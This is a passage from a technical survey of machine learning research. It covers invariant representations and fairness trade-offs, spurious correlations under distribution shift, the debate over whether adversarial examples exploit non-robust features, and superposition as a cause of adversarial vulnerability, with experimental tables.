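where Dep measures statistical dependence and $\lambda$ sets the weight on invariance. Each coordinate of $Z$ is a weighted sum of similarity scores between the input and the training examples. Dep adds up the squared covariances between these coordinates and a rich family of functions of the other variable. With these choices, the problem reduces to finding the leading eigenvectors of a matrix equation, which a computer can solve directly, with no risk of getting stuck at a local optimum. Repeating the calculation for values of $\lambda$ from 0 to nearly 1 traces out the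 frontier.

The frontier that the paper calls exact is exact only for this family of encoders and this measure of dependence. The measure is sure to detect every kind of dependence only if the representation is approximately normally distributed.

The usual alternative is adversarial representation learning, which trains a second network, the adversary, to predict $A$ from $Z$ and trains the encoder to make it fail. This adversary does not perturb inputs. Sadeghi and colleagues built an artificial dataset on which this approach fails. Some coordinates of the input are the cosine of a random angle plus a little noise, and $A$ is the sine of that angle. The cosine determines the size of the sine but not its sign, so an adversary that minimises squared error always predicts zero, and the encoder gets no signal to remove the information about $A$ that $Z$ contains.

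Adversarial methods also gave unstable results on US census data, where the task was to predict employment independently of age. An earlier method that measures only linear dependence did as well as the new one on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where the label was high cheekbones and the nuisance was gender combined with age.

Later work suggests that the computed frontier was incomplete. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) made a new estimate by training the whole network on the raw data instead of starting from fixed features. Of the existing methods, the one from 2021 came closest to the new estimate, but it did not cover the full range. Most of the more than 1,000 pre-trained image models tested were far from the new frontier, though a few went past it on one dataset, probably because they had learned from additional data.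 The new estimate is not guaranteed to be optimal either. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor, 2024) gives a way to compute the optimal frontier without training a representation, which could be used to check it.

A method can fall short of the frontier for reasons unrelated to invariance. The Adult dataset records whether a person in the 1994 US census earned at least $50,000, as 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, a representation could hold 0.628 bits of information about income and none about gender. Their adversarially trained network held 0.202 bits about income and leaked 0.068 about gender. A network of the same design with no invariance requirement still held only 0.216 bits about income and leaked 0.092 about gender. The formula assumes that the input determines income exactly, but census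 answers do not, so most of the shortfall probably has little to do with invariance.

On the same data, Zhao and Gordon removed much of the dependence with little loss of accuracy. With a moderate weight on the adversary, the difference between men and women in the rate of predicted high income fell from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points, while the overall error rate rose from 15.7% to 16.6%. Multiplying the weight by ten reduced the difference only slightly further, to 2.8 points, and raised the error rate to 20.1%.

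### Where the loss comes from

The bound depends only on the gap between the groups' shares of 1s. If the label is independent of the nuisance, the gap is zero and the bound disappears. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) reports the same for regression. Dehdashtian and colleagues found a practical example in FairFace, a dataset of face photographs, where they could predict sex fairly across racial groups without losing accuracy. So the argument gives no reason to avoid invariance to, for example, the position of a digit that is equally likely to appear anywhere. Such invariance can still reduce the margin, as it did for the white and black dots, but that is a separate problem.

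Removing a correlated nuisance causes the loss only if the representation must be fully independent of the nuisance. Invariance as Pohl and colleagues measure it is a weaker requirement, because it holds the target fixed. In the coin example, the representation $Z = Y$ meets this requirement perfectly, since it never varies with $A$ among inputs with the same label, and it still allows 100% accuracy. Fairness researchers apply the same idea to predictions under the name equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups for each true label.

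A perfect classifier always satisfies equalised odds, but real classifiers are imperfect, and requiring them to satisfy it can lower their accuracy. On CelebA and census data, Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated that the best achievable accuracy was about 20 points below a perfect classifier's under a loose requirement of this kind and about 40 points below under a strict one.

### When the correlation breaks at deployment

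All these limits describe accuracy on data with the same correlation as the training data. To see what happens when the correlation changes, suppose the input still reveals $A$ exactly but reveals $Y$ only through a cue that is right 75% of the time, whatever the value of $A$. In training, the best classifier copies $A$ and is right 80% of the time. If the coins agree only 20% of the time at deployment, its accuracy falls to 20%. A classifier that copies the cue is right 75% of the time in both settings, so it is more accurate than the one that copies $A$ whenever the coins agree less than 75% of the time.

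Requiring independence from $A$ on the original training data would damage this cue. Since the cue tracks $Y$, it equals 1 for 65% of inputs with $A = 1$ and for 35% of those with $A = 0$. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, first remove the correlation from the data by giving each example the weight $P(Y)/P(Y \mid A)$. For the coins, this is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 when they agree and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 when they disagree. In the reweighted data, the coins agree half the time and the cue is independent of $A$, so requiring independence does not damage it.

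Puli and colleagues tested this on photographs in which 90% of waterbirds appeared against water and 90% of landbirds against land, and then reversed the proportions. They did the same with chest X-rays from two collections, one supplying 90% of the pneumonia cases in training and the other 90% of the healthy ones. They gave the method the border of each image as the nuisance.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, applied invariant risk minimisation to text. This method does not need anyone to name the nuisance, but it needs at least two training sets in which the nuisance's correlation with the label differs in strength. It penalises a representation if the classifier on top of it could do better by adapting to one of the sets. In one experiment, the classifier had to distinguish thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. Inserted words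 matched the label 70% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and never in the final test.

| Task | Training | Correlation as in training | Correlation reversed | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | Ordinary | 91% | 66% | |
| | Invariant | 85% | 83% | 26% |
| Pneumonia in X-rays | Ordinary | 89% | 37% | |
| | Invariant | 75% | 61% | 37% |
| Thriller or romance | Ordinary | 81% | 15% | |
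| | Invariant | 79% | 73% | 4% |

The last column gives the share of inputs from the reversed setting above which the invariant model is more accurate overall, assuming deployment mixes inputs from both settings. For the film plots, a small risk of reversal justifies the invariance. The case is weaker for the X-rays, where the accuracy of 61% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A variant of the method that trained on generated X-rays instead of reweighted ones reached only 41%.

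Grunenwald and colleagues tested invariant training on nine combinations of dataset and correlation type. It lowered performance by 2.2 to 11.7 points when the correlation held and raised it by 6.9 to 58.1 points when the correlation was reversed. They trained only a final linear layer on a fixed language model, so the results may not carry over to fully trained networks. If the correlation is equally strong in both training sets, the penalty cannot detect it and the method reduces to ordinary training.

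The strength of the penalty also matters, especially when the nuisance has a meaning of its own. In film reviews with actors' names inserted as misleading cues, a strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with the wrong name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. The invariant feature may sometimes be too hard to find. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) constructs datasets in which exhaustive search can identify this feature from a moderate number of examples. If a related search problem is as hard as the paper assumes, no efficient algorithm can do so from a similar number.

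## Training on images that look mislabelled: the evidence for non-robust features

A classifier trained on waterbirds photographed mostly over water loses accuracy when the birds appear on land. This failure appears only on new data where the correlation between bird and background has changed. But if a classifier relies on a faint pattern in the pixels, an attacker can reverse that pattern in any single image without a person noticing. Such a classifier does well on ordinary test images but fails under small perturbations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers do rely on such patterns. Their main evidence came from training networks on images that look mislabelled to people.

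### Many weak clues and one strong clue

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple kind of dataset on which high accuracy requires fragile features. As in Kamath and colleagues' model of rotations, each input combines one number that predicts the label reliably with many that predict it weakly. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let each input be a list of 101 numbers. The first number equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. The other 100 are independent and normally distributed, with mean $0.3y$ and variance 1.

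The sign of a single weak number matches the label only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has the same mean, $0.3y$, but its standard deviation is only 0.1, because averaging 100 independent numbers divides the standard deviation by 10. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.6 (an L-infinity ball with ε = 0.6) can subtract $0.6y$ from each weak number, which moves its mean from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$. The first number is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 cannot change its sign.

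| Classifier uses | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One weak number | 62% | 38% |
| The average of 100 weak numbers | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong number | 95% | 95% |

The attacker needs a smaller shift when there are more weak clues. With 10,000 clues, a mean of $0.03y$ for each is enough for 99.9% accuracy, and shifting each clue by 0.06 reverses the sign of its mean.

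No cleverer combination of the clues avoids the problem. If the strong number is right with probability $p$, Tsipras and colleagues prove for every classifier that

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{error rate on ordinary inputs}$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. On ordinary inputs, the strong number contradicts the weak ones about 5% of the time, so a classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by following the weak ones in those cases. Under attack, the contradiction arises 95% of the time, which is 19 times as often, and these inputs are indistinguishable from the ordinary contradictory ones. An error rate of 1% on ordinary inputs therefore limits accuracy under attack to 19%, and an error rate of 4% limits it to 76%. More training data would not raise these limits, because they come from the distribution itself.

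Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so it favours the weak clues even though they are not invariant to small changes. When the weak clues are slightly stronger, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives accuracy above 99% on ordinary inputs and below 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of $p$ on both. Linear classifiers trained on MNIST behaved similarly. Restricting a classifier to the pixels most closely related to the label made it more robust without adversarial training, and adding the remaining pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

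### Definitions

Ilyas and colleagues turn this example into general definitions. A feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to an input, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the attacker has chosen the worst perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\text{useful:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

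$$\text{robustly useful:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second even with $\gamma = 0$. The attacker can therefore make the feature's correlation with the label negative on average.

In the example, the scaled average of the weak numbers has a usefulness of 0.95 on ordinary data and −0.95 under attack. The strong number has a usefulness of 0.90 on ordinary data and 0.30 under attack. The non-robust feature is therefore slightly more useful than the robust one on ordinary data, which is all that ordinary training takes into account.

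Ilyas and colleagues also calculate what adversarial training does when each class follows a normal distribution. Consider two independent measurements, one with mean $2y$ and variance 1, the other with mean $0.2y$ and variance 0.0025. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 2 and 80. It relies mostly on the second measurement, because this varies so little, although a shift of 0.4 would reverse it. Adversarial training with small L2 perturbations leaves the means unchanged but makes the classifier act as if each variance $v$ were

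$$\frac{v}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda} + \frac{v^2}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the allowed perturbation grows. At $\lambda = 10$, both weights are about 1.7. The first measurement now contributes about ten times as much as the second to a typical score, and a shift of 0.4 in the second no longer matters much.

Such training lowers accuracy in this model, but not necessarily in others. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still finds one that is accurate but not robust.

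### Filtering the training images

If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Nobody knows how to edit these features by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Let $g(x)$ be this network's representation of the image $x$ in the last layer before the class scores.

1. Take a training image $x$ with label $y$, and pick another training image at random.
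2. Adjust the pixels of the second image in 1,000 small steps to bring its representation as close as possible to $g(x)$.
3. Store the result with the label $y$.

The random image has no systematic connection to $y$, so any feature the filter network ignores should carry no information about the label in the new "robustified" set. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with attacks limited in L2 norm.

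| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The control shows that regenerating the images does not by itself make a network robust. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the images encode more than the filter's parameters.

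The filtering recovers only part of the robustness that adversarial training provides. Some of the gap arises because filtered images differ from ordinary ones. At ε = 0.25, the new network correctly classified 62.5% of attacked images when the test images were also filtered, and 48.3% when they were not.

### Labelling each image with the attack's target

The filtering experiment suggests that non-robust features make a network fragile. To test whether they also help it classify ordinary images, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only these features pointed to the right class:

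1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, choose a target class $t$.
3. Use projected gradient descent to find an image within a small L2 distance of $x$ that the network assigns to $t$.
4. Store that image with the label $t$.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the stored images, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

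For CIFAR-10, the distance limit was 0.5. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, so a change of this size, spread evenly, moves each value by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 256 brightness levels. The stored images look almost the same as the originals. A person checking the training set would see a cat labelled "deer" and conclude that the label was a mistake.

Ilyas and colleagues chose $t$ in two ways. In one set they picked it at random, and in the other they used a fixed permutation that moved each class to the next one on the list, so $t$ was deer for every cat and frog for every dog. They repeated the experiment on restricted ImageNet, which groups some classes from a large photograph collection into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and insects.

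| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random $t$, labelled $t$ | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class, labelled as the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on the first dataset and 11% on the second. The new networks therefore learned something true about the classes, even though almost every label contradicted what the image showed.

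The permutation gives lower scores but stronger evidence. With random targets, an image's visible content is unrelated to its label until the perturbation, which can create a slight correlation. For instance, if a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, an attack towards "cat" can raise it by 0.1 in every image labelled "cat". People would not notice the difference, but a network could learn from it. With the permutation, the visible content already predicts the wrong label perfectly. Every image labelled "deer" shows a cat, and a small perturbation cannot change that. A network that learned from the visible content would label an ordinary cat "deer" and get almost every test image wrong.

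To see which clues the networks followed, Ilyas and colleagues scored them against the true labels and also against the shifted ones.

| Network that produced the perturbations | Agreement with true labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The network in the upper row relied mostly on the faint clues, even though the visible ones were perfectly consistent. In the lower row, the perturbations came from a network that relies little on faint patterns, so they contained few such patterns. The network trained on these images learned the visible content and reproduced the label permutation.

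### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues found that an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, including networks trained on different images. This is easier to explain if the networks rely on the same non-robust features, which belong to the data, than if each network has its own random flaws. In the example with 100 weak numbers, every classifier that averages them fails under the same shift, whichever sample it learned from.

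Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the permuted set, with perturbations made for ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from the set were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. A correlation across five architectures is weak evidence, but later experiments on perturbations that do not transfer support the same link.

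### Leaked features and copied networks

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a network could learn from faint traces of robust features. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on these alone. With random targets, it reached 23.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from robust features. A more flexible classifier might have extracted more. With the permutation, it scored 6.8%, below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the permuted case.

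A different objection is that the new network copies the old one, since the old one determined the training set. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to relabel its own training images. He discarded the images it had labelled correctly and trained a new network on the 18,768 errors. The new network reached 49.7% test accuracy, although none of the images had been perturbed and every label was wrong. Wallace also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 91% accuracy using only pictures of clothing that another network had labelled as digits.

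In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that the first network passes something on to the second, and they identify it as features. A network that labels a horse on grass as a frog may have learned that frogs have green backgrounds. A second network can learn this from the wrong label, and it often helps with real frogs. This reply is convincing on this point, but Wallace's results do show that networks can learn from wrong labels without adversarial perturbations. If copying were the whole explanation, any set of images labelled by the first network should work about equally well, but they do not.

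### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that fool one network without containing anything useful. He trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting points. His attack then minimised the sum of two losses, one for the target network $f$ with the wrong label $t$ and the other for the ten networks $f_i$ with the true label $y$:

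$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

This favours images that fool $f$ and none of the others. The attack still succeeded at least 98.6% of the time. Nakkiran measured how often the resulting images fooled a newly trained network, then used them to repeat the permutation experiment on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Fools a new network | Agreement with true labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
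|---|---|---|---|
| L2, standard | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, modified | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| L-infinity, standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, modified | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on the modified examples learned only the visible content. The old network assigned these images to their new labels with high confidence, so copying cannot explain why networks learned more than that from the standard examples. The table also shows that the preference Ilyas and colleagues observed depends on the attack, since with the standard L-infinity attack the new network classified images by their visible content more often than by the faint patterns.

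Nakkiran also built a dataset in which such flaws arise without any non-robust feature. Each image is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear rule separates black from white even when an attacker may change every pixel by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. A network trained on 10,000 of these images was also robust after one pass through the data. But once it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, pixel changes of 0.01 were enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. The memorisation had bent its decision boundary close to the ordinary images. Overfitting is thus one source of such flaws, and superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, may be another.

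Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples exploit flaws in networks while others exploit patterns that predict the label, and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They argue that removing the flaws will not be enough, because the second kind would remain. Nakkiran's experiment supports this narrower thesis, since the perturbations that did not transfer were also the ones from which networks learned nothing.

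The definition is harder to defend. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Suppose we take the strong number from the earlier example and add a pixel pattern that is unrelated to the label and varies by only 0.01. After scaling, the mixture has a usefulness of 0.64, all of which comes from the strong number. An attacker who may change each number by 0.1 can shift the scaled pattern by 10, which is enough to outweigh the strong number and make the mixture non-robust.

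Engstrom and colleagues reply that the permutation experiment excludes this case even though the definition allows it. The attack would reverse only the useless part of the mixture and leave the robust part attached to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on ordinary images. This is a good defence of the experiment, but it leaves "non-robust feature" without a satisfactory formal definition. Nakkiran calls the existing definition vacuous because, under it, every dataset has non-robust features.

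### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how many adversarial examples are of each kind. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaged the copies' class probabilities. Their score is the distance between the averages for the original and adversarial images, divided by the typical distance between two ordinary images from the same two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the copies' predictions about as much as a real change of class would. If the score is near 0, the perturbation affects almost only the attacked network, and Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs.

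Two checks support the interpretation. The first repeated the permutation experiment. Training on standard adversarial examples gave a test accuracy of 33.4%, and training on examples made by Nakkiran's method gave 7.8%. The second applied the same kinds of small random crops, rotations and colour changes that were used to train the network. Standard examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while 86% of those made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label.

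The next table shows the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.10, for L-infinity attacks of increasing size.

| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 0.2 | | |
| Sharpness-aware | 27.8 | 16.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 | | |
| Adversarial | | | 42.8 | 36.6 | 24.5 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary, on robustified images | | 40.3 | 30.9 | 9.6 | | |

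For an ordinary network, most successful attacks at the smallest perturbation size are bugs, but almost none are bugs at 8/255, a common size in tests on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training makes both kinds of attack require larger perturbations. Sharpness-aware training, which keeps the loss low when the network's parameters change slightly, makes bugs rarer but has little effect on features. The average L-infinity perturbation needed to change the four copies' predictions was 0.013 with or without it, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

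The percentages for the weakest attacks may overstate the number of bugs. A change of 1/255 fools the ordinary network on only about a third of images, presumably those already close to its decision boundary. Such a change could weaken a genuine feature enough to change one network's prediction while the average of the others barely changes, and the score would count this as a bug. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds.

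### Other training objectives

All these networks learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn in other ways. They used the filtering procedure to make robust and non-robust versions of two datasets, then trained networks on them under four objectives. One was ordinary classification, and the other three do not use labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images.

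On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 under ordinary classification but only 0.14 with a diffusion model. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even if the architecture was the same.

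Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training, and so not "real" features. This conclusion assumes that a real feature must help under every objective. Ilyas and colleagues require only that a feature correlate with the label, and training without labels won't necessarily preserve a faint pattern that predicts them. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but Li and colleagues' results narrow the explanation of transfer by showing that training two networks on the same data is not enough to make them share weaknesses.

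Li and colleagues also tested the robustified images with AutoAttack. An ordinary classifier trained on them had 18.9% accuracy at an L2 ε of 0.5, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. Under L-infinity attacks of 4/255, accuracy was only 0.2% for the worst of the four objectives. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that vulnerability does not come from the data alone.

Crawford and colleagues explain the same weakness differently. In their replication, adversarial training gave 61.6% accuracy at 8/255, and ordinary training on robustified images gave 2.0%. Fewer than 10% of the successful attacks at that size were bugs, as the table above shows, so the network trained on robustified images had apparently learned non-robust features again. When Crawford and colleagues used this network as a filter, the new images resembled those from an ordinary network. They argue that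 robust features partly consist of non-robust ones, so a filtered image still contains fragile pieces that ordinary training can use separately. On this view, the filtering experiment is still evidence that the data matter, but the filtered set never contained only robust features.

### Medical images

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with random targets on five collections of small medical images. The new networks did better than chance on all five. They reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Goh's objection to random targets applies here, so leaked robust features may account for some of this accuracy, and the permutation would have been the better test.

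Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary and adversarial training, testing the models on clean images and on images with artificial damage such as blur, noise or changed contrast.

| Images | Training | Clean | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

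Adversarial training did better on damaged images in four of the five collections, all except pneumonia. For a hospital whose scanners differ from those that supplied the training data, this advantage could matter more than losing ten points of accuracy on clean images. The experiment does not show whether the advantage would carry over to such a hospital, because it used artificially damaged images instead of images from other hospitals. Mouton and colleagues also note that they did not train the ordinary networks on damaged images, which might have closed much of the gap.

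### Errors on unaltered photographs

Non-robust features might also mislead a network when nobody has attacked it. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, across 1,000 classes.

| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary network right** | 33,071 | 5,002 |
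| **Ordinary network wrong** | 2,140 | 9,787 |

The robust network correctly classified 2,140 images (4.3% of the total) that the ordinary network got wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that fine detail misled the ordinary network on many of these. When they filtered out the fine detail, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. But the same filter caused it to misclassify about 15% of the images that both networks had got right. Since the filter made the ordinary network lose many more images than it gained, fine detail helps that network far more often than it misleads it.

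The recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2,140 images are by definition ones that the ordinary network gets wrong, so any alteration can only raise its accuracy on them. If many of them lie close to the decision boundary, almost any small change will correct some. Other results in the paper fit this reading. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 images out of the set and 873 new ones in. The ordinary network's average confidence was also lower on these images (0.52) than on the 5,002 that it alone got right (0.66). The sets for two different architectures usually shared less than 15% of their combined images.

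Zhang and colleagues also transplanted the fine detail of a misclassified image onto an image that both networks classified correctly. The ordinary network then gave the second image the first one's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. They infer that the detail causes the error only in combination with the rest of its own image. A non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, has to predict a label across many images, as the patterns in the permuted training set did. Detail that causes an error in only one image does not meet this condition and is more like the flaws that Nakkiran found.

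## Storing more features than dimensions: superposition as a cause of adversarial vulnerability

Nakkiran traced some of a network's flaws to memorised wrong labels, which cleaner data should prevent. Another proposed cause, which would remain even with unlimited correct data, is that a network often has to distinguish more features than its layers have dimensions. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from a representation of 512 numbers. The directions it uses must overlap, which makes its estimate of each feature depend on the others.

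In research on superposition, a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a floppy ear, that a layer represents as a direction. Ilyas and colleagues instead use the term for any function of the input. The layer's vector $h$ is the sum of the feature directions $v_i$, each multiplied by that feature's strength $a_i$ in the current input. At most $m$ directions in an $m$-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, so a layer that stores more than $m$ features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

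To read feature $j$, a later layer takes the inner product of $h$ with $v_j$. If all directions have length 1, the result is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the strength that the later layer needs. The second is interference, the sum over all other features of each feature's strength times its overlap with feature $j$. The readout is invariant to changes in the other features only if all these overlaps are zero.

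### One hundred features in twenty dimensions

Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the overlaps between $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions cannot fall below a fixed total:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d\,(d-m)}{m}$$

Here the minimum is 100 × 80 / 20 = 400. Directions that spread evenly through the space reach this minimum, and each feature then accounts for 4 of the 400. That is about 0.04 for each of its 99 pairings with other features, so a typical overlap is √0.04 = 0.2.

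Now suppose an attacker changes the feature strengths by a vector of L2 norm 0.2 to raise the readout of one target feature.

| What the attacker changes | Rise in the target's readout |
|---|---|
| The target alone | 0.2 |
| The other 99 features, at random | typically 0.04 in size, up or down |
| The other 99, each in proportion to its overlap with the target | 0.4 |
| All 100, in the best combination | 0.45 |

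In the third row, each of the 99 features changes by only about 0.02 and moves the readout by about 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, but these contributions add up because they all have the same sign. Random noise of the same size has a tenth of the effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Changing every feature except the target moves the readout twice as far as changing the target itself. In general, this ratio is $\sqrt{d/m - 1}$, which is 1 for 40 features in 20 dimensions and 3 for 200.

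Besides making a layer react to some changes that it should ignore, superposition makes it miss some that it should detect. Twenty numbers cannot represent 100 independent feature strengths, so some combinations of changes to those strengths leave the representation unchanged. Shi and colleagues give an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If all three features are present with equal strength, their directions add up to zero, which is also the vector for an input with none of the features. The two inputs therefore share a pre-image.

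### Why ordinary inputs cause little trouble

Superposition works because most features are sparse, meaning they are absent from most inputs. Suppose only one of the 100 features is present, with strength 1. The readouts of the other 99 should be 0 but are typically 0.2 or −0.2. The next layer can add a bias of −0.2 to every readout and then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This removes both errors but also lowers the readout of the present feature from 1 to 0.8.

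The attack in the third row of the table defeats this filter because the filter is set for typical interference, while the attacker chooses the worst case. If ordinary interference already gives an absent feature a readout of 0.2, the attack raises it to 0.6, and 0.4 remains after the bias is applied.

The link to adversarial examples comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Their toy model is a small network trained to compress a list of feature strengths into fewer numbers, then reconstruct the list using a bias and a ReLU. When most features were present in every input, the network kept as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them along overlapping directions.

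Elhage and colleagues then attacked these networks with changes of at most 10% of the average input's L2 norm. They calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the weights, because gradient descent had worked poorly. On very sparse inputs, the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, which leaves no gradient to follow. The damage from the attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that superposition, unlike the distortions that memorisation causes, can be the best solution to the task even with infinite data. They were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of practical networks superposition explains.

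### Intervening in toy models

A correlation between crowding and vulnerability does not show which causes the other. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) intervened in both directions, using the same kind of toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units.

To vary the amount of superposition, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data in which each feature was present in 100% to 10% of inputs. Sparser features led to more features per dimension and greater vulnerability, except for a dip in vulnerability where the models stored features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but part of the reason may be that a ReLU removes the interference that a feature causes in its absent opposite.

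To change robustness, they trained new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models trained at the same sparsity. In the pair whose overlaps they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs on which the models are tested, so the first intervention is not a direct test of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should make the sparser models look more robust, not less. The adversarially trained models provide a partial check, because superposition varies across them at a fixed sparsity and they follow the same trend. But they were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as how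 crowded they are.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

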